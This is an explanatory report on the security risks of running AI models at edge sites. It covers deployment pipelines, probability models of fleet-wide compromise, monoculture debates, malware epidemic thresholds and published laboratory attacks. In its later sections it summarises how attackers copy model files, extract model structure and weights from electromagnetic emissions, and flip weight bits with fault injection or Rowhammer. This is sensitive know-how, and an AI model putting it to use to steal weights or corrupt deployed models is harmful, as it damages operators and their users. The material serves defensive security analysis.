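# Running AI models at the network edge: how it widens the attack surface, and what contains the damage

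## How AI models come to run at the network edge

Edge AI means running a trained AI model on or near the device that produces its data, instead of in a distant data centre. There, the model performs inference, computing an output from new input such as a camera frame or a spoken question. Phones, cars, drones, industrial controllers and medical devices can do this on their own chips. In 2026, telephone, cable and content-delivery companies also began putting AI servers in the smaller facilities from which they already serve customers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in guidance that took effect in July 2026, lists the usual reasons for edge AI: shorter delays, less long-distance traffic, data that stay in a chosen place, service that survives a lost connection and, potentially, lower cost.

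Edge deployment adds many points at which an attacker can put data into a system, take data out or make it act. Together, these points are called the system's attack surface. A company that runs a model at a thousand edge sites instead of three data centres has a thousand locations to guard, and each may hold a copy of the model and a connection back to the centre. The sites also tend to run the same model on the same software and take updates from the same source, so an attacker who gets into one may learn something useful for attacking the others or reach a system they all rely on.

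### Where a model can run

Edge and cloud form a continuum, which LF Edge, the Linux Foundation's umbrella group for edge computing, describes as stretching from centralised data centres to equipment in the field.

The outermost place a model runs is the edge device itself, which may be a camera, phone, vehicle, sensor or controller. A thief can carry many of these away. The next step in is the customer's premises, where a server in a factory, shop or hospital runs models for the machines around it. The network operator's own buildings come after that. The research firm Omdia splits these into two groups, according to *Is the “far edge” a bridge to far to cross*, a blog post from the engineering society IEEE ComSoc. The "far edge" consists of cell sites, exchange offices and neighbourhood hubs, while the "near edge" consists of central offices, large telecom data centres and headends (the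 buildings from which a cable company feeds its local network). Content-delivery sites, which keep copies of web pages and video close to viewers, belong roughly at this level too. Regional data centres are further in, followed by the central cloud, a small number of very large buildings that many customers share and that are far from most users.

In this report, an edge site is a small computing location near users that runs models for many devices. A fleet is all the devices or sites that one operator runs and updates together.

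Telecom companies are unsure how much inference will happen in their own buildings. In a 2025 Omdia survey reported by IEEE ComSoc, 15% of them named the far edge as the main location for inference, and 11% named the near edge. They expected most inference to happen on end devices and on customers' premises, where physical protection is often weakest.

### From training to the next update

Comcast, the American cable company, chose three uses of AI for a field trial in 2026. One was a small language model that answers the telephone for shops and books appointments. A model of this kind typically passes through nine steps, and an outsider has some opportunity to attack at each.

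1. A developer trains the model centrally. Training adjusts the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes. NVIDIA's *AI Grid Hardware Reference Design* assigns this work to one class of large machine and gives regional hubs and edge sites smaller servers built for inference. Outsiders can get in very early, because developers often use public data and start from models or code libraries that somebody else published.

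2. Engineers compress the model to fit smaller hardware, often by storing each weight with fewer bits. Eight billion weights at 16 bits each fill 16 gigabytes; at 4 bits they fill 4. A tampered conversion tool could alter the model here. Even an honest one produces a new file, to which tests of the original do not strictly apply.

3. The operator places the file in a model registry, the store from which sites fetch models. It can also record a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. A digital signature adds proof of origin: the operator signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone holding the matching public key can check that the owner of the secret key approved exactly this file. A thief with the secret key can sign a malicious model, and sites that trust the key will accept it.

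4. The control plane, meaning the central systems that decide which model and settings each site runs, sends out the instruction to install. In NVIDIA's *AI Grid Control Plane Design* the same layer also decides where each individual request runs, weighing delay, cost, model capabilities, site health and spare capacity. A stolen administrator account gives an attacker all of these powers. A compromised site might manage something smaller by reporting false health figures and so drawing more requests to itself.

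5. Each site downloads the file and, if the operator has set this up, checks the hash and signature. Someone on the network path can try to block the file, swap it, or supply an old version whose signature is still valid.

6. An inference server, the software that loads a model and answers requests to it, reads the weights into memory. Under it lie an operating system and containers, which keep programs apart; the stack in NVIDIA's *AI Grid Software Reference Design* is meant for many customers at once. A malicious model file can exploit a flaw in the loading code. An intruder who controls the machine may be able to copy the weights, which gives white-box access: possession of the model's weights and structure, where an ordinary user sees only its answers.

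7. Requests arrive. Every caller can choose what to say to the model, and for a vision model anyone who can stand in front of the camera can choose what it sees. Some operators also leave inference servers open to the whole internet.

8. The site sends telemetry back to the centre. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises operators to collect inference counts, confidence levels, delays and errors along with ordinary security logs. An intruder can falsify all of it. This traffic also runs from the least protected part of the system to the most important part, so a flaw in the software that receives it could open a way inwards.

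9. The developer corrects or retrains the model and the cycle begins again. Devices that are offline miss the update and keep their known flaws for longer. The channel that delivers the cure is also, by design, a route for new software into every site.

All sites depend on the same model, signing key, registry, control plane and code libraries inside the inference server. These are shared components, meaning that compromising any one of them affects many sites at once. Uniformity is a selling point of such systems. NVIDIA wants applications to behave identically in a central facility, a regional hub and an edge node. This saves the operator work, but it also lets an attacker practice on one site an attack that will probably work on the next.

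The added danger from running a model at many sites depends on three quantities: the chance *p* that an attacker compromises a given site in some period, the number of sites *N*, and the chance *r* that a compromised site lets the attacker reach a shared component. Moving a model to the edge raises *N* by definition. Whether it also raises *p* depends largely on how the operator guards the sites, and *r* depends on what the control plane, the registry and the telemetry systems will accept from a site.

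### Why operators want the extra sites

The telephone model also shows the commercial case. Callers notice a lag once a reply takes longer than about 500 milliseconds, according to NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, in *Building the AI Grid with NVIDIA*. Five things have to fit inside that half second:

- the network round trip, from the caller to the model and back;
- queueing, while the request waits for a free processor;
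- tokenisation, which turns sound into units the model can handle (NVIDIA counts speech recognition and speech synthesis here);
- prefill and decode, in which the model reads the prompt and produces the first piece of its answer;
- voice activity detection, which works out when the caller has stopped speaking.

Location mainly affects the round trip and the queue. The round trip alone is a weak argument for the edge. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so a data centre 2,000 kilometres away adds at least 20 milliseconds there and back. Real routes are longer and slower, but the round trip is still a small part of 500 milliseconds. ABI Research's *NVIDIA Launches AI Grid Initiative with AT&T, Comcast, and Other Major Telcos* also argues that for many language-model applications most of the delay comes from computation, and that moving the model closer may bring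 only marginal improvement. AT&T's Yigal Elbaz, quoted by IEEE ComSoc, doubts that saving another millisecond or two justifies pushing computing power to the far edge.

The better argument for the edge is that a shorter network trip lets operators keep their processors busier. In the simplest textbook model, a machine that needs *S* milliseconds per request and is busy a fraction *u* of the time takes an average of *S*/(1 − *u*) milliseconds to handle a request, including waiting. If *S* is 50, a machine that is busy half the time takes 100 milliseconds, and one that is busy 90% of the time takes 500. An operator with a fixed limit on delay must therefore leave expensive processors partly idle, but can use more of their capacity if the network takes up less of that limit. The gain depends on how much time the machine already had for waiting and computing. Suppose a shorter trip frees 50 milliseconds.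 If the machine previously had 200, permitted use rises from 75% to 80%, which hardly justifies a new building. If it had only 75, permitted use rises from 33% to 60%, and the same hardware does 80% more work.

Comcast tested this, and NVIDIA published the results in 2026. Comcast ran a small voice model from Personal AI on four NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation), first in a single central cluster and then spread across four sites, and tested both arrangements with a burst of simultaneous conversations. The distributed version kept latency within 500 milliseconds in every scenario. Its cost per token (the small unit of text or sound that such models process) was 52.8% lower than the central cluster's at ordinary load and 76.1% lower during bursts. Throughput at the four sites reached 42,362 tokens per second in the burst, 80.9% above baseline, while the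 central cluster's throughput fell.

These figures come from NVIDIA, which sells the processors and notes that results in production may vary with the model, the workload and the network. Queueing theory alone favours the single cluster, because any free processor there can take the next caller, while four separate sites can have one overloaded and another idle. The edge sites' advantage must therefore come mostly from the shorter network trip, as NVIDIA also says, and it should shrink if the central cluster is nearer or the model slower. Results from four processors are also a poor guide to the cost of running hundreds of sites. ABI Research expects substantial spending on hardware, cooling and site upgrades, and warns that the machines may be underused.

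The case for edge inference is stronger for video because video produces so much data. NVIDIA estimates that analyzing footage from 1,000 high-resolution cameras at the edge cuts the constant load on long-distance links from tens of gigabits per second to the low single digits. The company calls the numbers illustrative, but the lower one is plausible, since 1,000 reduced streams of 2 megabits per second add up to 2 gigabits per second. ABI Research considers nearby inference necessary for robots, vehicles and industrial machinery because a central cloud cannot meet their time limits.

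### What is running and what is only announced

NVIDIA calls a network of such sites an AI grid and publishes a reference design for it, a blueprint of hardware and software. In March 2026, six operators announced that they were building to this design: AT&T, T-Mobile US, Comcast, Charter (under its Spectrum brand), Akamai and Indonesia's Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. Atri, in *NVIDIA, Telecom Leaders Build AI Grids to Optimize Inference on Distributed Networks*, says telecom and cloud companies could use about 100,000 network data centres worldwide. Far fewer of these buildings hold AI processors.

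The largest headline number comes from Akamai, the content-delivery company, which announced AI orchestration across more than 4,400 edge locations, along with thousands of GPUs (Akamai, 2026). Most of the GPUs are outside those edge locations. Fierce Network's *Akamai gears up for edge AI with new inference cloud* reported GPUs of the new type in 17 cities when the service started in late 2025, and Akamai's brief for buyers lists 20 initial locations. According to Akamai, the edge locations store reusable answers and run short programs, while the heavy models run in its core cloud and in dedicated clusters. Akamai planned to add cities as demand grew, so the count may have risen since.

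AT&T has come closest to ordinary commercial use, though at very few sites. ABI Research reports that AT&T works with the network-equipment maker Cisco in six regional data centres and has ruled out GPUs at cell sites for now. According to Fierce Network's *Nvidia GTC*, those data centres run software that monitors camera feeds in a Dallas entertainment district for spills, obstructions and intruders, as well as a commercial pilot project for an oilfield-services firm in Louisiana.

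Comcast has about 200 edge locations that could house GPUs, by ABI Research's count, but its 2026 announcement was for a field trial. Fierce Network's *Comcast’s future is on the edge (cloud)* describes these locations as clusters of off-the-shelf servers that already run the software connecting customers' cable modems to the network. An AI service placed there would share a site with the software that customers' broadband depends on.

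Spectrum began with remote rendering of film graphics, which uses the same processors as AI inference. By September it had begun to activate computing power across its network, which has more than 1,000 facilities within 10 milliseconds of 500 million devices, according to *Spectrum to Demo AI Computing at the Network's Edge at SCTE TechExpo* (Butts, 2026). One partner's software makes Spectrum's GPUs appear as ordinary machines in a customer's cluster, alongside those rented from the big cloud companies. This is convenient, but it means that software settings, more than distance, separate the edge site from its customers' other systems.

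TelecomTV's *Nvidia plots AI grids with operators, partners* described the business case as unproven in March. Several earlier attempts by telecom companies to sell edge computing had failed for lack of demand. For the operators' own sites, *N* was in the single digits or low tens where there was a firm count of live GPU locations. Hundreds or thousands more locations were in prospect.

Even a deployment with few sites can affect many devices. The Cisco platform beneath AT&T's deployment already manages mobile connections for 293 million subscribers, 130 million of them vehicles, according to Cisco figures reported by Fierce Network. Most of those devices may have nothing to do with the AI grid, but they depend on a platform that the grid now also uses.

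## What probability models say about many sites and shared parts

Suppose an operator runs a model at 200 edge sites, and attackers have a 1% chance of compromising any given site within a year. If the compromises are independent, the chance that all 200 sites stay safe is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one break-in is about 87%. For *N* sites, each with probability *p* of compromise, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

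That figure is misleading on its own because it counts incidents and ignores their size. On average, two of the 200 sites are compromised in a year, and two sites serve 1% of the users. A single central service with the same 1% chance of compromise also exposes 1% of users on average, but it exposes all of them at once, about one year in a hundred. With 200 independent sites, the chance that ten or more are compromised in the same year, affecting at least 5% of users, is below 1 in 20,000. Spreading the service out makes incidents more frequent but smaller. A hospital group that cannot tolerate a total outage may prefer this, while a company that must report every breach to a regulator may not.

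Edge sites are often easier to break into than data centres, although the comparison assumes they are equally hard. If *p* is 3% at the edge, the average share of users affected is 3%, whether there are 20 sites or 2,000. So weaker protection at each site raises the average harm, but the number of sites alone does not.

The calculation also assumes that break-ins at different sites are independent, which is harder to defend when every site runs the same software. At the opposite extreme, attackers can get in only through a flaw that all sites share, and those who find it use it everywhere. The chance of any break-in then drops from 87% to 1%, but the average share of users affected is still 1%, and the operator again faces a rare total loss. In an intermediate case, a shared flaw has a 0.5% chance of bringing down every site, and each site has a separate 0.5% risk. The operator then has a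 63% chance of at least one break-in and a 0.5% chance of losing all 200 sites. Under full independence, the chance of losing all 200 in one year would be 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Shared flaws make the worst case far more likely without changing the average share of users affected.

### What a route to a shared component adds

The average itself rises when a compromised site can lead an attacker to something all the sites depend on, such as the control plane or a signing key. If a compromised site gives the attacker this access with chance *r* = 5%, each site has a *pr*, or 0.05%, chance of starting a fleet-wide compromise. The chance that at least one of the 200 sites does so is 1 − (1 − *pr*)ᴺ, or about 9.5%, compared with a 1% chance of total loss for the central service. An attacker could also attack the control plane directly, without compromising an edge site, and a 1% chance of that succeeding would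 add nearly another percentage point.

For small probabilities, the formula is close to *N* × *p* × *r*. If edge sites and the central service have the same *p*, the edge fleet is less likely than the central service to suffer a total loss only when *r* is below roughly 1/*N*, which is 0.5% for 200 sites and 0.1% for 1,000. If each edge site is three times as likely to be compromised as the central service, *r* has to be below a third of that.

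The inputs here are illustrative rather than measured, and the results depend heavily on one assumption about *r*. The formula gives each compromised site an independent 5% chance of reaching the shared component. In practice, the route may exist for every site or for none, depending on whether the software that receives telemetry has an exploitable flaw. If 5% is instead the chance that such a route exists at all, the chance of losing the fleet is 5% of 87%, or 4.3%. At 1,000 sites, the chance is 39% under the formula's assumption and 5% under this one. The 1/*N* rule is therefore cautious, but even under the second assumption the example fleet is four times as likely to suffer a total loss as the central service.

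Different defences change different parts of the formula. The table uses the version with a separate 5% chance at each site, and counts users as affected if their own site is compromised or if an attacker reaches them through a shared component.

| Arrangement | Chance of any compromised site | Chance that an attacker reaches a shared component | Average share of users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
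| One central service, *p* = 1% | 1% | 1% (everything) | 1% |
| 200 independent sites, nothing shared | 87% | none | 1% |
| 200 sites, *r* = 5% | 87% | 9.5% | 10.4% |
| The same, with *p* halved | 63% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| The same, with *r* halved | 87% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| The same, in ten groups that share nothing with each other | 87% | 9.5% (almost always one group) | 1.9% |
| The same, with a staged release that always stops an attack at the first 5% of sites | 87% | 9.5% | 1.5% |

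Locks, fast patching and fewer open services lower *p*. Narrow permissions for each site and strict checks on what it sends back lower *r*. Separate keys and control planes for each region don't change *p* or *r*, but they reduce the number of sites behind any one shared component. In this example, that helps much more than halving either probability, though it costs more to run. Staged release does well in the table because the example assumes it never fails, but an attacker who controls the release system could skip the stages.

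The same arithmetic covers accidents. Cloudflare's outage of November 2025, in which one faulty file spread across its network, needed no attacker.

### Measuring one site's attack surface

The formula takes *p* as given. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, proposed a way to compare how exposed two similar systems are, which is a step towards knowing which of them has the higher *p*. They count three kinds of resource that an attacker can use to send data into a system or get data out. On an edge site these would include:

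- methods, the pieces of code through which data enter or leave: here, the code that accepts requests, loads model files, installs updates and sends telemetry;
- channels, the connections an attacker can use: the public line for requests, the private lines to the control plane and model registry, and any maintenance port on the case;
- untrusted data, the stored items that both the system and an outsider can read or write: possibly model files, settings, saved answers and logs.

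Manadhata and colleagues score each resource by dividing its damage potential by the effort an attacker needs to use it. A plain count would treat a public request line and a locked-down update service as equals. A method's damage potential depends on the privileges its code runs with, a channel's on its protocol, and stored data's on its type, since files can hold programs, unlike some other kinds of record. Effort depends on the access rights an attacker must first obtain. Adding up the scores separately for methods, channels and data gives three totals.

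This example rates damage and effort on an invented scale from 1 to 5, and the score is damage divided by effort. Code that handles requests with full administrator privileges (damage 5) and accepts them from anyone (effort 1) scores 5. If the operator requires a customer login (effort 3), the score falls to 1.7, and if the code also runs with ordinary privileges (damage 2), it falls to 0.7. An update service with full privileges that accepts only the operator's own credentials (effort 5) scores 1.

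Moving a server from a data centre to a street cabinet barely changes the list of resources an attacker can use, because the software is the same, but it reduces the effort needed to reach them. A maintenance port that was once behind guards and cameras is now behind a cabinet lock, and a thief can take the disk home. Adding sites also changes the control plane's score. Its telemetry receiver may accept data only from the operator's own sites, but an attacker who wants to send it data now needs only enough effort to break into the weakest of 200 sites.

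A high score on this measure means that an attacker could exploit any existing flaws with less effort and more damage, not that the code has many flaws. The measure leaves out side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from physical traces such as a chip's power use or timing and are easier for someone who can hold the device. It also makes no sense to add up the scores of 200 identical sites, because the sum doesn't account for the fact that an attacker who finds a flaw in one site has found it in all of them.

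### The argument over software monocultures

Long before edge AI, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that the dominance of Microsoft Windows had created a monoculture, a population of computers all vulnerable to the same attacks. They wrote that an attack could threaten a whole society either by hitting a unique, indispensable target, such as an air-traffic control system, or by cascading from one machine to the next. Unique targets are identifiable, so an owner with enough money and trained people can guard them. Cascades are harder to prevent, and spare machines don't help if they have the same flaws and the attack can reach them too. They also observed that almost all the growth in the number of networked machines was at the edges, away from the specialists who watched over the core. They recommended using more than one kind of system.

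An edge AI fleet has both weaknesses, because its control plane is a unique target and its sites are a monoculture by design. Popular software may also have a higher *p*. The technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) described a "monoculture penalty" that arises because common products attract more attackers and because an infection spreads faster when most machines run the product it targets.

Schneier, who co-wrote the report, raised some of the best objections in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He pointed out that supposedly identical computers differ in their firewalls, settings and patches. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. This objection is weaker for edge AI, because operators work hard to remove those differences. His second point applies better to edge AI: experts can lock down one system more securely than less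 expert staff can configure two. In *Monoculture*, an exchange with Geer, Dave Aucsmith made a similar argument about cost, noting that airlines standardise their aircraft even though a design defect could ground the whole fleet. Schneier's last objection was that two variants are little better than one, and that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts.

Suppose two software systems each have a 1% chance of a disastrous flaw, independently. An operator who uses one of them everywhere has a 1% chance of losing every site. An operator who runs each on half the sites has about a 2% chance of losing at least half and a 0.01% chance of losing them all. Both operators lose the same amount on average. But if any compromised site can lead to the control plane, the second operator is worse off, because a flaw in either system opens a route to the whole fleet.

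Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reached much the same conclusion in a workshop report for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. They distinguished three kinds of attack. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how a machine is set up, and using a single expert-built configuration reduces them. Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software, and uniformity makes them worse. Trust attacks use one compromised machine to reach others that trust it, and variety makes them easier because the attacker can start with the weakest machine. Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with uniform desktops, to randomise details such as where programs sit in memory, and to redesign its networks so that machines trusted each other less. With this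 kind of randomisation, an exploit that works on one machine is likely to crash another. A crash is acceptable at an edge site whose callers can go elsewhere, but not in a vehicle that needs its vision model at that moment.

Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, tested whether diversity improves security, using simulations that represented each computer as a graph of applications, library functions and operating-system functions. Diversity did not always help. The result depended largely on the quality of the alternative versions, since replacing good code with worse code gives an attacker more flaws to exploit. Assuming that different versions have unrelated flaws also overstated the effort an attacker would need. The two most effective defences were reducing the number of exploitable flaws and enforcing tight access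 control, which blocks every call or connection that nobody has explicitly authorised.

For an edge operator, this suggests working on *r* before paying for variety. A second software system limits the damage from a common flaw only if an attacker cannot reach the same control plane from its sites. Measuring how uniform deployed models are would also show how much variety could be gained.

### When malware spreads from site to site

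In the *p*, *N*, *r* model, an attacker can move from a site to the centre and from there to all the other sites. If sites can connect to each other, the attacker can also move directly between them. Epidemic models cover this case, and their main result is a threshold below which an outbreak dies out and above which it can reach much of the network.

In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié analysed malware that gets one attempt at infecting each neighbour of an infected machine, with probability β of success, before someone cleans or disconnects that machine. The network can be written as a table with a 1 wherever two machines are linked and a 0 elsewhere. The table's largest eigenvalue, λ₁, is roughly the factor by which the number of routes through the network grows with each extra step. The number of routes of *t* steps therefore grows like λ₁ᵗ, and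 the chance that malware succeeds along any one of them is βᵗ. If βλ₁ is below 1, longer routes contribute fewer and fewer infections, and an outbreak that starts small stays small.

In a full mesh of 200 sites, where every site can reach every other, λ₁ is 199 and the threshold for β is about 0.5%. At β = 0.4%, an outbreak that starts at one site infects fewer than five sites on average, including the first. If β rises to 2%, the average is about 192 of the 200, according to the formula that Draief and colleagues give for large meshes.

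If the same sites connect only to a central hub, λ₁ falls to about 14, and where the infection begins matters more. With β = 5% on every link, an outbreak reaches 11 machines on average if it starts at the hub and about 1.5 if it starts at a site. In real update systems, infection spreads more easily from the hub to sites than the other way, because sites install nearly everything the hub sends. If the chance of spread is *r* = 5% from a site to the hub and nearly 100% from the hub to each site, the result is the earlier model with one infected site, in which the outbreak stays at that site 95% of the time and spreads to the whole fleet the other 5%.

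*Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) showed that across a wide range of published infection models, the network's shape affects the threshold only through λ₁. A value of βλ₁ above 1 does not prove that a large outbreak will follow, though a value below 1 is still reassuring. Draief and colleagues give the example of machines linked in a ring, where an outbreak stays small even when βλ₁ exceeds 1.

Dividing a fleet into groups raises the threshold if the groups are truly separate. Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks*, studied machines that can catch the same infection again after recovery, as a device does when a restart clears the malware but leaves the flaw. They proved that an isolated community never has a lower threshold than the whole network. They then ran the model on recorded contacts among 369 residents of the English town of Haslemere, divided into eight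 communities. At the infection rate they chose, the infection would have died out in two of the communities if they had been isolated. With the links between communities in place, it persisted in all eight. An operator who draws regional boundaries but leaves a few working connections across them may get little protection.

The speed of repair also matters. *Internet malware propagation* (2026) models malware among connected devices and finds that the model's threshold is most sensitive to the transmission rate, two control measures, and how often users reset their devices and credentials. *GTI-mSEMP Framework* (2026) includes the attacker's and defender's choices in the threshold for a network of gateways, routers and outlying devices. Both results are theoretical, and neither paper gives a value of β for an AI fleet.

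### The case that local inference reduces exposure

Other researchers argue that running models locally makes a system safer. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on attacks and defences for models that run entirely on a device. They write that local inference gives users direct control of model and data, reduces exposure to network attacks, and "narrows the attack surface to the device itself".

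This is right for a phone that transcribes its owner's speech without a connection. Nobody can intercept a recording that never leaves the phone, and there is no central store of everyone's recordings to steal. As with the independent sites, each break-in exposes little. An attacker who wants a million people's recordings has to break into each phone or find a way to reach them all together. In *SoK*, Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues (2024) also call centralised AI a single point of failure, but they add that edge AI puts models on many devices, "each potentially vulnerable".

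The argument is much weaker for a telecom company's edge site, which still takes requests from many customers over a network and depends on a central control plane. Shorter routes expose the data to fewer intermediate systems, but the operator has added machines without removing the central system. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, accept that local processing reduces the data sent and stored centrally, but also that distribution expands the attack surface and complicates maintenance. They also warn that a compromised update server can spread malicious code widely. The offline phone faces this risk too, each time it connects to fetch a new model.

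The device itself can also be a large target. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that many studies have bypassed the isolation meant to protect models on devices. About a third of the attack papers they surveyed concern adversarial attacks, which feed a model altered inputs to make it err, but none of the defence papers addresses these attacks. Half of the defence papers deal with theft of the model or other intellectual property, compared with only about a quarter of the attack papers.

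Much of the disagreement arises because people want to protect different assets. Local inference helps keep users' data secret but makes the model harder to keep secret, because every device holds a copy. For control of the fleet, a careful operator can make *r* very small by accepting almost nothing from the devices. For the weights, *r* is close to 1 wherever a device stores them unprotected, since whoever controls the device can read them. In the 200-site example, the chance that somebody obtains the model within a year is then 87%, not 9.5%. Having the weights does not give an attacker control of the other 199 sites. The attacker's gain depends on how easily they can extract a usable model from captured hardware and how well attacks built with that copy work elsewhere.

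## Laboratory attacks on a captured device

Someone with an edge device on a workbench can open the case, read the storage chip, connect to maintenance ports and measure the processor's power use or the radio waves it gives off. They can also run the device for weeks on inputs of their own choosing, out of the operator's sight. What they get out of it depends on their equipment and patience. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, sort attackers roughly by the access they have. The group, based at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describes four profiles:

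- Query access: the attacker chooses inputs and sees the outputs that the device normally gives.
- Software control: the attacker controls an application, driver or operating system on the device, but not any hardware-protected area.
- Device capture: the attacker holds the device and can read its storage, use debug ports, measure power or electromagnetic emissions, and try to cause simple faults.
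- Laboratory access: the attacker can also strip the packaging from a chip and touch its internal wiring with microscopic probes.

The attacker profiles overlap. A thief who holds a device does not automatically control its protected software, and some attackers can cause hardware faults using software alone. Oesch and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a device is secure should therefore state the resources they assume an attacker has: how many queries or measurements, how much time and equipment, and how many captured devices. Recent experiments provide some of these figures, mostly for device capture.

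### Copying the model from storage or memory

The simplest way to steal a model is to copy its file. Nayan and colleagues (2024), reviewed by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, analysed more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted about 16,500 models. Taking apart the app packages worked for 49% of the models, or 34% if each distinct model is counted once. Encryption offers limited protection because the app has to decrypt the model to use it. DeMistify, another tool from 2024, generates scripts that make an app run its own model for the attacker, and it succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps.

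An attacker with software control can also infer a model's structure from how long each operation takes. Kim and colleagues (2024) did this on a phone's graphics processor with at least 97% accuracy. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), a literature review for Google, describes malware that exploits the programming frameworks through which applications use AI processors.

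If a device's files and software are well protected, a thief can attack the hardware instead. Engineers use debug ports to inspect a chip during development, and a port that the maker forgot to disable may expose the working memory, where the weights are often unencrypted. Memory chips also keep their contents briefly after losing power, and a cold-boot attack reads them in that interval. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists an earlier cold-boot attack that recovered weights from Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in AI accelerator, although the attacker still had to search through many possible model structures.

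Some edge devices use FPGAs, chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after manufacture. The Starbleed attack of 2020 let attackers decrypt and forge the configuration files of two Xilinx chip families using only the port that loads those files. Oesch and colleagues caution that the flaw doesn't necessarily extend to other chips. They also note that encrypting the configuration doesn't protect weights that the chip loads separately from external memory.

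### Reading a model from its emissions

Side-channel attacks work because a processor's power use and electromagnetic field vary slightly with the numbers it is handling. Researchers developed them to steal cryptographic keys. A neural network has much more to extract. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026) point out in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that a key is short and has a fixed length, while a network may have millions or billions of weights. Attackers generally need to recover the model's structure before its weights.

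*TPUXtract* recovers a model's structure. Kurian and colleagues attacked Google's Edge TPU, a low-power AI chip, on a Coral development board. They removed the cooling fan, placed a probe over the chip and recorded its emissions as it ran a model. They then identified the layers one at a time, running candidates on the same board and choosing the one whose emissions matched best. Each layer has 5,530 possible configurations, and finding the right one takes about three hours. At that rate, the smallest of their 18 test models, with 28 layers, takes three and a half days, and the largest, with 242 layers, takes a month. The errors were small; in one model, they read a layer of 965 nodes as having 963.

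This attack assumes the attacker can load other models onto the device, which the device's maker can try to prevent. Kurian and colleagues also assumed that the attacker would correctly guess which earlier layers feed into the points where a model's branches join, because the emissions did not always show this.

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, describes an attack on a neural network's weights. The attack targeted two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for robots, cameras and similar devices. A layer of the network multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results in steps. An attacker who knows the inputs and the running total can calculate, for every possible value of the next weight, how many bits would change in the chip's memory register. Over many inputs, the correct value gives the best match with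 the measured emissions. The attacker then moves on to the next weight. The attack needs so many recordings mainly because a graphics processor does many calculations at once, which creates noise.

| | Google Edge TPU | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Kurian and colleagues | Horvath and colleagues | Horvath and colleagues |
| Recovered | 99.91% of layer settings in 18 models, no weights | 9,564 weights and biases from two layers | 316 weights from one layer |
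| Recordings | One per candidate layer | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million |
| Time | About 3 hours per layer | 10 days to record, 1 to 2 days to align, then 6 minutes per weight | 1 day to record, 1 day to align, then 5 minutes per weight |
| Equipment | Probe on a motorised table, oscilloscope, device that triggers recording | Probe, fast oscilloscope, graphics card for analysis | The same |

The Jetson results fall far short of extracting a whole model. EfficientNet-B0, the target, is a small image classifier with about five million weights, so 9,564 weights are roughly 0.2% of it. At six minutes per weight, the whole model would take 57 years on one machine, or three weeks on a thousand. Horvath and colleagues expect the same number of recordings to be enough for further layers. They say that full extraction was beyond their means but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state.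 A language model with eight billion weights would be 1,600 times larger than EfficientNet-B0. Kurian and colleagues wrote in a later paper that nobody had yet demonstrated a side-channel attack on a language model running at the edge.

The newer board was harder to attack in one respect because it adds four products in a single step. Beyond the first layer, an attacker has to guess four 8-bit weights together, which means 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. Inputs that set three of the four products to zero avoid this problem, and this method worked on a network with only one layer. Horvath and colleagues had not established whether it works deep inside a larger model. They also gave their target random weights, assumed that the attacker knew the model's structure, and practised on an identical board. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which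 is hard to do for a camera on a public street.

If a device processes faces or medical scans, the input may be more sensitive than the model. *Leaking at the Edge*, a 2026 conference paper by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes an attack that uses the Edge TPU's emissions to try to recover the input.

### Changing what a model computes

An attacker can also make a processor skip an instruction or produce a wrong result by briefly lowering its voltage or disrupting its clock signal. If the skipped instruction was a security check, the attacker may get into locked software. The CLKSCREW (2017) and Plundervolt (2020) attacks caused such faults without touching the hardware, by misusing processors' own power-management controls. Mohammadi and colleagues note that active interference of this kind often leaves detectable traces, while listening to emissions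 usually does not.

Flipping a single bit of a weight can do a lot of damage, depending on the bit. A computer stores a 16-bit weight in a form of scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. If the weight is 0.5, flipping the last digit bit changes it to about 0.5005, which hardly matters. Flipping the top exponent bit changes it to 32,768, and this one weight can then dominate everything else in its layer. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers find GPU vulnerability with catastrophic effects* describes such an attack on graphics processors, which researchers presented in 2025. They found that flipping one exponent bit could massively reduce a model's accuracy. They flipped bits with Rowhammer, a technique that repeatedly accesses some rows of memory cells to disturb the charge in neighbouring rows.

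According to the university, the users most at risk are those who manage cloud systems where several customers share a processor. An edge site that rents out its processors to many customers is much closer to that case than a camera is. Many edge devices store weights as 8-bit whole numbers, which have no exponent. Flipping one bit can turn a weight of 10 into −118, a serious but limited error.

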